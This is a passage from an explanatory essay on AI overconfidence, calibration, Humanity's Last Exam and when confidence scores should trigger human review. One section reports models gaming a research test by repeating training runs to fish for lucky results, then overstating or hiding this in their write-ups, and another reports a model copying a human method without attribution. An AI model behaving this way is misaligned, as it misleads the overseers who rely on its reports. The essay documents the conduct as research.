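With the ordinary method, GPT-4o was more confident on the harder set. When it estimated its score without answering, its confidence fell by 50 points from the easier set to the harder one, while its accuracy fell by 38. Responsiveness was therefore about 1.3, compared with below 0 under the ordinary method. The sets differ in more than difficulty, and two sets are too few to establish a trend, but the same model can evidently show a severe hard-easy effect or a reversed one, depending on the prompt.

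Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer interferes with the model's assessment of the question, though they say the mechanism remains unclear. They also found that a model's stated confidence rose when they told it to play an expert and fell when they told it to play a layperson, while its accuracy changed little.

They conclude that models are less sensitive to difficulty than people are. Their human figures come from Moore and Healy's trivia quizzes, in which people were unusually sensitive to difficulty. The models answered multiple-choice science questions, so the comparison isn't fair. School level also poorly predicted which questions were hard for the models. When Claude 3 Sonnet answered without stating its confidence, it got 44% of high school physics questions right and 51% of college ones.

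### Rating difficulty without solving the task

A reviewer could try to avoid the problem by asking a model which tasks are difficult before it attempts them. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested this approach on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. In a separate conversation, each model rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. The table groups the ratings into quarters, from easiest to hardest, and shows how often the same models solved the problems in each quarter.

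| Rated difficulty | Accuracy | Share of problems the model never solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 14.2% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 12.8% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 20.4% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 42.3% |

The ratings identify the hardest problems reasonably well but are almost useless for predicting accuracy on the rest. Accuracy was no better on problems rated 1 to 4 than on those rated 4.2 to 6.5. Across all the ratings, the correlation with accuracy was only −.185.

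This probably understates how well some of the models judge difficulty. The quarters mix ratings from different models, and a weak model that rates every problem as easy would obscure the relation even if it ranked the problems in the right order. The correlation also doesn't measure the size of any overconfidence, because a difficulty rating of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of success.

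The experiment's main purpose was to measure the effect of irrelevant information. Akimitsu added to each problem a passage, typically about 37 words long, that looked relevant but wasn't needed. This reduced accuracy by 12.3 points on average. Accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the problems that models had rated easiest and by 6.1 points on those rated hardest. Part of that difference arises because the models never solved many of the hardest problems even without the added passage, so their accuracy on those couldn't fall.

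The models did not rate the altered problems as harder. Their ratings were 0.18 points lower on average, although the difference could be chance (p = .071). The extra passage makes the problems harder without making them look harder. Reviewers who checked only the problems that a model rated as difficult would miss many of these errors. The paper's title overstates this evidence, because the models rated the difficulty of the problems, not their confidence in their answers.

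### Agents that predict their own success

Longer tasks give a judge more chances to misjudge the difficulty. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) reports an experiment in which people predicted whether they would pass three levels of a task. At the training level, 87% passed, but even after four rounds of practice, participants put their chances at only 77%. They lowered their estimates too little for the two harder levels and were overconfident at both.

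In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident. Most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this than the others. Claude models were an exception, as the more capable ones were less overconfident and better at telling which tasks they would solve.

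Barkan and colleagues then tested whether models learn from failure. A model received nine job offers in a row, each for a programming task that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. It could accept or decline each offer, and it saw the results of the jobs it accepted. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, which meant that accepting every offer would earn nothing on average.

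After eight offers, all the models still predicted that they would succeed more than half the time, but several had become more careful. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its predictions somewhat but cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions or choices, and its profits stayed near zero. All the models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated probabilities, so the poor results came mainly from the probabilities. The models that improved did so mostly by accepting fewer jobs, and only slightly by getting better at telling which jobs they could do.

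In a third experiment, ten models tried to fix real software problems, using tools up to 70 times per problem. After every step, the model estimated its chance of eventual success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each problem. Reasoning models did no better than the others, though they had done better on LifeEval.

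The Sonnet models quickly became more confident on problems they would solve, which at first improved their discrimination. But their confidence also gradually rose on problems they would fail, and by the later steps their discrimination was worse than at the start. A reviewer who looked only at late estimates would have had less useful information than one who looked at earlier estimates.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied newer models on harder problems. They randomly drew 100 programming tasks from a benchmark whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the probability of success. The second agent made its estimate either before the attempt, with only the problem and the existing code, or afterwards, with the proposed solution.

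| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after searching for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

(The figures for estimates before the attempt and after the bug search are the sum of actual success and the overconfidence score.)

With 100 tasks, each success rate has a standard error of about 4 or 5 points, so chance can't explain overconfidence of 34 to 55 points after the work was done. Random errors near the ends of the scale can't explain it either, because the actual rates are well away from 0%. The results show that overconfidence on difficult work can be far larger than the 17 points Baranski and Petrusic found in people making their hardest visual comparisons. They don't demonstrate a hard-easy effect on their own, because the study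 has no easy set of tasks for comparison.

Seeing the finished work did not help the agents spot failures. The area under the ROC curve, which is .5 for guessing, was between .51 and .58 for estimates made afterwards and between .53 and .64 for estimates made beforehand. The early estimates did better in every comparison, but the differences are too uncertain to show that they are more accurate at spotting failures. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible solution distracts the agent from what made the task hard. On one task involving a web browser's dark mode, an agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the solution depended on a setting that it couldn't look up. After the attempt, the estimating agent found the code's logic sound and gave 82%, but the solution failed.

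Telling all three models to search for bugs reduced their overconfidence. On a task that required adding a field to a library catalog, an agent doing an ordinary review gave the solution an 85% chance of being correct. An agent looking for bugs correctly noticed that another part of the program would still leave the field out, and gave the solution a 25% chance.

For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the bug search lowered confidence by 11 points on successful solutions and 12 on failures, so the agent became more pessimistic overall without getting better at finding mistakes. When Kaddour and colleagues instead recalibrated its ordinary estimates, the expected calibration error fell to 1 point, compared with 30 for the bug search. But the agent's discrimination was only .58, so the recalibrated estimates would still be of little use for deciding which solutions to check. For the other two models, the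 bug search lowered confidence more on failures than on successes, though these differences could be due to chance.

Estimates made during the work were no more helpful, because confidence fell by nearly the same amount whether the attempt was going to succeed or fail. When the agents were three quarters of the way through, average confidence had fallen to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 67% for Gemini 3 Pro and 17% for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 went from overconfidence to underconfidence on the same tasks. The Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment instead became more confident as they worked. The two studies used different models, tasks and prompts, and in the earlier one each agent estimated its own success, so they don't show why the direction differed.

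Asking several models would not have solved the problem either, because their errors overlapped. Before the attempts, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

A model may have information about its chances of success that its stated confidence doesn't reflect, as Baranski and Petrusic found with people's response times. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used the numerical activity inside three small open models to predict whether agents would succeed. On three kinds of programming task, this worked better than methods that use only the model's visible output. This approach requires access to the model's internals, and results from small models may not carry over to the largest ones.

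### Overstated results in written reports

Newer models also overstate their success in their written accounts of their work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had up to 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips to invent a new way of training AI models. The test compared their methods with a recent one by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement after a correction for its slower training, and Fable 5's achieved none.

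Both models' write-ups overstated their results and the originality of their methods. The models had repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method seem to work. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's left them out. In terms of the hard-easy debate, the models had selected for luck, and a new run would on average fall back toward the true result.

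The models' working notes show that both recognized that the repeated runs would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 wrote that it was doing them "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A better estimate of their chances would therefore not have made the write-ups accurate, so this error differs from reporting too much confidence. Owen and Bye don't claim to know how much of the models' behavior was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

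Epoch also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the human method in training. Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of that method but didn't mention where it came from. Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main innovation, although the change contributed little to its result. The researchers did not ask any of these models for a probability of success, so the test can't show how much their confidence changes with difficulty. It does show that a reviewer who relies on a model's own account of its work to decide what to check can miss failures, even when the model's notes include the reason for doubt.

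## Overconfidence on exams built from questions that models failed

Some of the largest calibration errors recorded for AI models come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, and the data company Scale AI released it in 2025. GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 89 points. But the organizers kept only questions that leading models had failed, so some of that error comes from selection. The exam is useful for estimating how much of the error does, because the organizers described their filter in detail and have since tested dozens of newer models.

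### The filter

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected its questions from nearly 1,000 experts, who competed for $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Before anyone could submit a question, software tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. It also tested questions without an image on two more versions of o1. A question with a short exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess.

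The software logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 of them passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees and the organizers then chose the 2,500 public questions and a private set. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

The filter selects questions that models failed, and most of those failures were stable mistakes rather than bad luck. If bad luck had been the main cause, the models would have got many of the same questions right on a second try. When the organizers retested the four main filter models, the models scored between 2.7% and 8.0%. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions, which make up 24% of the exam and have at least five options each, could account for up to about 5 points of those scores.

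### How much overconfidence the filter can create

The table shows a perfectly calibrated model that answers 1,000 submitted questions. The organizers then keep only the ones it gets wrong.

| Stated confidence | Questions | Right (removed) | Wrong (kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| 60% | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| All | 1,000 | 670 | 330 |

Before the filter, the model averages 67% confidence and gets 67% right. On the 330 questions that remain, it averages 45% confidence and gets none right. As in Dorst's recipe of removing the true claims from a test, the model can't lower its confidence on just the 50 remaining questions it rated at 90%, because it can't distinguish them from the 450 it got right at the same confidence.

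But the model's average confidence does fall, from 67% to 45%, because a calibrated model makes more of its mistakes when it is less sure. This puts a rough limit on how much the filter can explain. OpenAI's o1 averaged 93% confidence on the exam. A calibrated model that was 93% confident on every attempt would get only about 7% wrong, so only about 7% could have passed the filter. In fact, about 19% passed. At that rate, a calibrated model could average at most about 81% confidence on the questions that got through.

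The automatic filter alone therefore can't explain o1's 93%, assuming the human reviewers did not favor questions on which models were especially confident. The model was probably overconfident about the submissions even before the filter. Selection could still have contributed to that overconfidence, since people competing for prizes had an incentive to submit questions they expected to fool a model.

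### Why the error falls as scores rise

The exam's calibration error is a variant of the ECE that squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each confidence group, averages the squares and takes the square root. By this formula, the error can't be smaller than the gap between overall confidence and overall accuracy, although some published errors are up to 3 points smaller. If a model is overconfident overall, adding its accuracy to its error therefore gives a rough upper limit on its average confidence.

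The table combines launch results from Phan and colleagues with later results from the *Nature* version of their paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). It also includes the top three entries on the late-2026 leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Rough upper limit on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
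| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75% |
| First place, late 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 94% |
| Second place, late 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 67% |
| Third place, late 2026 | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |

At launch, models typically had calibration errors above 80 points and accuracy below 10%. The late-2026 leader has less than half of o1's error, but it may be just as confident. A model that states 93% confidence on every question has an error of 85 points if it gets 8% right and about 38 points if it gets 54.8% right. The leader's error of 39 points is almost exactly what o1's level of confidence would produce at the leader's accuracy.

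The second-place model's average confidence can't be much above 67%, so it is clearly less confident than o1 was. GPT-5 was also less confident than o1, since its average confidence can't have been much above 75%. The second-place model has almost the same accuracy as the third-place model, but its error is 31 points lower. Both took the same exam, so a difference in how hard the questions were for them can't explain that gap.

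The top models on the leaderboard have therefore not become steadily less confident. In August 2025, the leading entry on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page had 25.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 50. The leader in late 2026 had an error 11 points lower, but its accuracy was 29 points higher, so its confidence was probably higher too.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a Risk Index that averages six tests of risky behavior, one of which measures miscalibration on this exam. A model that answers more questions correctly without changing its confidence will score better on that test and look safer on the index.

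### o1 and o3 on hard and easy questions

In April 2025, Scale AI investigated why OpenAI's newest models had much lower calibration errors than older ones. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the exam with GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems that these models almost always solve.

| Model | Exam accuracy | Exam confidence | School math accuracy | School math confidence | Responsiveness |
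|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (text questions only on the exam) | 13.4% | 96% | 96.2% | 100% | .05 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 96.4% | 100% | .08 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 96.9% | 99% | .28 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 96.7% | 84% | .38 |

From the easy questions to the hard ones, o1's accuracy fell by 88 points and its confidence by 7, which gives a responsiveness of about .08. For o3, accuracy fell by 76 points and confidence by 29, or about .38. Lower overall confidence in o3 doesn't fully explain the difference, because its confidence was 16 points below o1's on school math and 38 points below it on the exam.

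The filter makes this comparison somewhat unfair, because o1 had to fail a question for it to be included and o3 did not, which could have lowered o1's accuracy relative to o3's. But even if o1 had got 50% of the exam right, its responsiveness would have been only about .15. The filter also doesn't easily explain o1's higher confidence, because removing the questions that o1 got right should have lowered its average confidence.

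These figures don't show that o1 ignored clear signs of difficulty, since many of the exam's questions may have looked like ones it usually got right. On LifeEval, where each question states the margin of error allowed, o3's responsiveness was .81. This higher figure fits the idea that models adjust their confidence better when the difficulty is visible, though the two tests differ in many other ways.

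o3's low confidence was also partly due to the prompt's wording. When Han and colleagues asked the models to explain their confidence figures, o3's average confidence on school math rose from 84% to 90%, and its calibration error fell from 24 points to 9. o3 didn't provide the explanations, but it no longer gave figures below 50%. Han and colleagues did not repeat the exam with this prompt, so they couldn't tell whether o3's confidence would have risen there too.

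### Random numbers as a baseline

A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Han and colleagues replaced each model's stated confidence with a random number from 0 to 100 and recalculated the error.

| Model | Error with its own confidence | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 83 | 45 |
| o3-mini | 80 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 57 | 39 |
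| o3 | 34 | 36 |

Random numbers did far better than o1's figures because they average about 50%, which is much closer to 8% than 93% is. Only o3 matched the random numbers, and its 2-point advantage was not statistically significant. o3's stated figures were spread almost evenly across the scale, much like random ones. Han and colleagues plotted accuracy at each level of confidence and saw no strong relation between the two.

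A model that got 20% of the questions right could score even better on calibration by stating 20% confidence every time, but it would have no discrimination, like Judge A, who gave every answer 70%. The exam's leaderboard reports accuracy and calibration error but no measure of discrimination, so readers can't use it to tell such a model from one that is less confident when it's wrong.

A model can also be overconfident about problems it chose because it expected to solve them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. After removing problems that were unclear or already solved, they had 87 left. The model's average confidence was 61.7%, but it solved nine, or 10.3%.

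| Stated confidence | Problems | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90% | 1 | 0% |

The calibration error was 51 points, but the area under the ROC curve was .714, so the model's confidence still helped identify the problems it would solve. A mathematician who tried only the 17 problems rated at 75% or higher would have got four solutions, more than three times the success rate on the rest. The .714 is very uncertain because there were only nine successes, some of them on closely related problems.

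*ConfidenceBench* (2026) similarly found that the most accurate of the 15 models it tested on 200 private questions was not the best calibrated. Several models scored worse than a random baseline, but two scored better than the human tester.

### Wrong answer keys

Some of the apparent overconfidence on Humanity's Last Exam comes from correct answers being marked wrong. If a question's official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is counted as failing, so the question is likely to pass the filter. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong official answers and all of these pass, while 15% of the sound questions pass. Then about 19% of all submissions pass, as on the real exam, and 26% of the questions that pass have wrong official answers.

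Human review could catch some of these errors, but Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to check a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. They later offered rewards for finding mistakes and had experts audit samples of the questions. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 questions as they stood, corrected 1,143 and classified 689 as uncertain. Some corrections changed only the explanation of the answer, which doesn't affect scores. The team then tested models on the text questions before and after correction.

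| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 40 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 45 | 36 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 56 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 56 | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 73 | 63 |

The corrections reduced these errors by 7 to 10 points. Average confidence over the full set hardly changed, so the improvement came almost entirely from higher accuracy. Faults in the exam caused much of the apparent overconfidence on the questions whose wording or official answer the team had changed. On those questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 points to 28.

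The models also had some ability to detect flawed questions. When Zhai and colleagues fixed errors in the wording, average confidence on those questions rose 2 to 11 points, depending on the model.

The corrections may exaggerate the improvement, because models helped check the questions. Experts made the final decisions, but they were more likely to reexamine an official answer if several models disagreed with it. They would have been less likely to notice an error that the models shared with the answer key. On the other hand, some of the 689 uncertain questions may also have wrong answers. Even after correction, the models in the table had errors of 32 to 63 points, so wrong answer keys explain only a modest part of the total error.

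### Do later models share the same mistakes?

The best argument that frontier models really are overconfident is that many have large calibration errors on the exam even though its questions were not filtered against them. Only models available in 2024 had to fail the questions. If a later model's mistakes were unrelated to those models' mistakes, the exam would be like a random sample of the submitted questions for that model, and its calibration error on the exam would fairly measure its calibration on all the submissions.

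But new models may make many of the same mistakes as old ones, since developers train them on similar text with similar methods. Suppose a new model is 80% confident in every answer and gets 80% of all submissions right. The more of the old models' mistakes it repeats, the more overconfident it will look on the exam.

| Share of exam questions the new model also gets wrong | Accuracy on the exam | Stated confidence | Overconfidence score |
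|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (mistakes unrelated to the old models') | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 80% | +40 |
| 100% | 0% | 80% | +80 |

The model in the middle row is well calibrated on the submissions but looks overconfident by 40 points on the exam, even though it wasn't used to choose the questions. Large calibration errors in later models are therefore weaker evidence of real overconfidence than they seem.

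Low accuracy alone can't show how many mistakes the models share, because some questions may be hard for every model. A more direct test would count how often a new model gives the same wrong answer as one of the filter models. On questions with exact answers, two models would rarely agree on a wrong answer by chance. Researchers would need to correct the answer keys first, because otherwise two models that both gave the right answer could be counted as sharing a mistake.

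Khaitan and colleagues' results suggest that the filter is not the whole explanation. No one had removed the problems that AI models could solve. The model chose problems on which its own confidence was high, which can't make a calibrated model look overconfident. If a model is right 60% of the time when its confidence is 60%, that remains true however high it sets the confidence threshold for choosing problems. The problems were unusual in that mathematicians had not solved them, but the model was supposed to take that into account. Its 51-point gap is strong evidence of real overconfidence on this kind of task, though probably a poor guide to how it does on ordinary questions.

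The gaps between confidence and accuracy are smaller on easier material and vary between models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a study of question-answering AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated under ordinary conditions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. The gaps were much larger on the harder programming tasks that Kaddour and colleagues drew at random.

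These results suggest that the filter and the wrong answer keys produced a large part of the 80-point errors at launch, but that many newer models are also overconfident on difficult work chosen without such a filter. The exam can't show how much of any particular model's error is real overconfidence.

### What a random sample would settle

The organizers could draw a random sample from the 70,000 logged attempts before looking at which ones passed, check the official answers carefully, and test new models on both the sample and the exam. If the answers a model gave with 90% confidence were right about 90% of the time on the sample but only 50% of the time on the exam, selection would explain the difference. If they were right only 60% of the time on the sample, the automatic filter could not have caused that 30-point gap between confidence and accuracy.

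That sample would still consist of questions people wrote to stump AI models. To remove this selection too, researchers could ask experts to record questions as they come up in their work, then sample from the full list without testing any on a model first. The set would contain easy questions as well as hard ones. If the experts also rated each question's difficulty in advance, researchers could check whether a model's confidence falls as the questions get harder.

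In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, an updated edition of the exam, that replaces some easy questions with harder ones from a held-out set. This keeps the exam useful for comparing strong models, but it could raise a model's calibration error even if the model has not changed.

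## Whether the cause matters when confidence decides what a person reviews

A manager who uses an AI model to process insurance claims needs to know which claims her staff should check, but she doesn't need a theory of overconfidence. People disagree about whether the explanation of the hard-easy effect matters for choosing those claims.

### Does an artifact need a remedy?

Merkle proved that even a perfectly calibrated judge shows the hard-easy effect, but he was writing about how psychologists diagnose judges and choose between theories of confidence. Although the proof seems to support the view that a model has no fault to fix if the effect is a statistical artifact, Merkle did not conclude that people can safely rely on the confidence judges report. He names finance, weather forecasting and eyewitness testimony among the fields where calibration matters.

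A user learns little from the hard-easy effect alone, as his perfect judge and his careless one show. A user could rely on the answers the perfect judge gives with 90% confidence, since nine in ten of them are right, but the careless judge's answers at 90% confidence are right no more often than its other answers.

The opposite view is that a misleading number harms the person who uses it, whatever made it misleading. Brenner and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who wins only 75% of the cases she is 99% sure of winning. Suppose her client would get $100,000 for winning and nothing for losing, and the other side offers $85,000 to settle. At 99%, going to court seems worth $99,000, so the client refuses. It is really worth $75,000, so refusing costs the client $10,000 on average. The loss is the same whether the lawyer is vain, misreads the law or makes random errors when she turns her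 impressions into numbers.

The exception is luck. If the 75% came from a few cases picked because she had lost many of them, it would be a poor guide to the next client's chances.

Other researchers care more about how confidence ranks answers than about the figures themselves. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study models that answer only when their confidence is high enough. They point out that recalibration usually keeps answers in the same order, so a user who accepts a fixed share of them will accept the same ones as before. If the manager's staff can check 200 of 1,000 claims, they will check the 200 with the lowest confidence, and lowering every figure by 20 points would not change which claims those are. In image recognition experiments, a common recalibration method reduced calibration error but barely helped the models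 choose which images to answer. Averaging five separately trained networks helped more because it changed the order.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) makes the same argument about models that score other models' answers. Calibration can correct the general level of the scores, but it can't make a judge give the better answer a higher score.

This view fits a team with a fixed number of reviewers. Even then, the answers most likely to be wrong are not always the best ones to check. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test of 720 answers, half of them wrong, of which 144 could be reviewed. When they ranked the answers by risk alone, almost all of the 144 selected were wrong, but only about 43 had a clear correction in the available evidence. When the ranking also took account of how fixable and how serious each error was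 likely to be, about 102 of the selected answers had a clear correction. The researchers planted the errors and no people reviewed the answers, so the size of the gain may not carry over to real review teams.

If the manager can change the number of reviewers, she also has to decide how many claims to check. To decide that, she needs to know how likely each claim is to be wrong, not just how the claims rank.

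### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an answer is right, c the cost of a review and L the loss from an uncaught error. Accepting the answer has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. If reviewers catch every error, reviewing it costs c. Review is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p) × L > c

or, dividing by L, when

1 − p > c / L

A person should review an answer when its chance of being wrong is greater than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs $1 and an error costs $10, that ratio is 10%, so the manager should accept answers with at least a 90% chance of being right. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) shows that the cutoff for accepting answers is lower if reviewers miss some errors.

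DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this cutoff minimizes expected cost if the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated. They also prove that if the model is too confident or too cautious by a constant amount, costs rise with that amount.

The bias in the hard-easy effect varies with task difficulty, and much of it may do no harm. Suppose a claim goes to a reviewer whenever the model's stated confidence is below 90%. If a claim has a 10% chance of being right and the model states 35%, the model is overconfident by 25 points, but the claim still gets reviewed. If a claim has an 88% chance and the model states 91%, the error is only 3 points, but the software accepts a claim that someone should have checked. The harm depends on how many tasks end up on the wrong side of the cutoff and how far their true chances are from it, which an average overconfidence score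 doesn't measure.

Calibrated confidence is not enough if the model itself decides when to ask for help, as some companies allow. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models a series of decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and told them how accurate a simple rule was in similar cases. They estimate that GPT-5-nano would escalate half its decisions at an accuracy of 91%, while GPT-5-mini would do so only at 53%, a difference that the same costs could not justify.

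### Confidence that varies too little but predictably

A straight line through the average results for the hardest and easiest settings of the LifeEval test by Michael and colleagues gives

stated confidence = 28.8 + 0.562 × true probability

with both figures in percent. Suppose a model follows this line exactly on every task. It is overconfident on tasks with less than about a 66% chance of success and underconfident on the rest. The table shows what happens to users who take its confidence at face value.

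| Lowest chance of success the user should accept | Correct cutoff for stated confidence | Result of using the left-hand figure as the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79% | The software sends every task to review |
| 50% | 57% | The software accepts tasks with a 38% chance of success |
| 36% | 49% | The software accepts tasks with a 13% chance of success |

With the 90% cutoff, even a task that is certain to succeed goes to review, because the line never rises above 85%. Suppose a check costs $1 and an error $10. Accepting a task with a 98% chance of success unchecked would lose 20 cents on average, but the user pays $1 to have it checked. With the lower cutoffs, the user pays for too few checks. The same hard-easy effect can therefore cause too much or too little review, depending on which side of the crossover the cutoff is on.

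Where errors cost far more than checks, the cutoff is high, and a model like this one wastes reviewers' time without letting extra errors through. But low cutoffs also occur in practice. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, describe a system that decides which of a model's content moderation decisions people should check. They set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an undetected error. At that ratio, review is worthwhile only if the model has less than a 36% chance of being right, as in the last row of the table. (Their published cost formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice, which would raise the cutoff to 68% for a calibrated score.)

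Bachar and colleagues chose the cutoff by testing a range of values on data set aside for the purpose, rather than relying on a formula. They kept the one with the lowest cost, which was usually near 50%. If the costs are right, this method corrects for predictable errors in confidence without anyone having to know their cause.

Medical researchers have found a similar pattern in scores that predict a patient's risk of disease. According to *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, overestimated risks are more likely to make using a score worse than treating nobody when the cutoff for treatment is high. Underestimated risks can make it worse than treating everybody when the cutoff is low. Even a score that beats both policies can be worth correcting. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues cite one that recalibration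 would substantially improve.

The LifeEval line averages eleven models, so it is not suited to correcting the confidence of any one of them. A line through the results for OpenAI's o1 on Humanity's Last Exam and school mathematics would not show underconfidence at any point. A person who reviewed only answers with confidence below 90% would probably miss most of o1's wrong answers on the exam, because its average confidence there was above 90%.

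Correcting confidence also magnifies its small errors. At a responsiveness of .562, a rounding error of 2.5 points becomes an error of about 4.4 points in the estimated chance of success. For Llama 3.1 70B, with a responsiveness of about .13, the same rounding error becomes roughly 20 points. Claude Haiku 3's confidence is nearly constant, so no formula could turn it into a useful estimate.

### Random errors in confidence

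If confidence contains random errors, a cutoff tends to let through the answers whose confidence is too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are right on average. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) extended this to anything chosen because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. Marks describes such curses as statistical artifacts, but the person who made the choice still tends to get less than they expected.

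For example, suppose a model handles 400 routine tasks, each with a 95% chance of success, and 400 hard ones, each with a 65% chance. Its stated confidence usually matches the true chance, but random errors change it to 65% on 100 of the routine tasks and to 95% on 100 of the hard ones.

| Stated confidence | Routine tasks | Hard tasks | Right answers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 300 | 100 | 350 of 400 | 87.5% |
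| 65% | 100 | 300 | 290 of 400 | 72.5% |

This produces a hard-easy effect. Mean confidence is 87.5% on the routine tasks and 72.5% on the hard ones, so the model is underconfident by 7.5 points on the routine tasks and overconfident by 7.5 on the hard ones. The effect comes entirely from noise, but that noise still costs money. The results below assume that a check costs $1, an error costs $10 and the cutoff is 90%.

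| Policy | Tasks reviewed | Uncaught errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the stated confidence | 400 | 50 | $900 |
| Recalibrate first | 800 | 0 | $800 |
| Know which tasks are routine | 400 | 20 | $600 |

Trusting the model's confidence costs more than checking everything. Recalibration lowers that confidence from 95% to 87.5%, which is below the cutoff, so staff check all 800 tasks and the user saves $100. But recalibration can't separate the 300 routine tasks from the 100 hard ones that received the same figure, and this lost discrimination accounts for the remaining $200.

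Careless recalibration can make discrimination worse. Some methods sort answers into wide confidence bands and give every answer in a band the same figure. Rabanser and Papernot warn against this because it removes any useful differences within the band, so a user with limited time has to choose among those answers at random.

Noise also makes a correction depend on the mix of tasks. Suppose that next month the model receives 200 routine tasks and 600 hard ones, with the same random errors as before. The tasks with a stated confidence of 95% will include 150 of each kind, and their success rate will fall from 87.5% to 80%. The old correction will then give a confidence that is 7.5 points too high, even though the model has not changed.

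A model that followed the LifeEval line exactly would not have this problem, because each stated confidence would correspond to a single chance of success, whatever the mix of tasks. But a test that reports only mean confidence and accuracy on easy and hard sets can't distinguish the two kinds of model, since both have a responsiveness of .5 or slightly higher. A researcher would have to compare accuracy across tasks that received the same stated confidence. When the noisy model states 95% confidence, its answers are right 95% of the time on routine tasks and 65% of the time on hard ones.

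### The same confidence on easy and hard tasks

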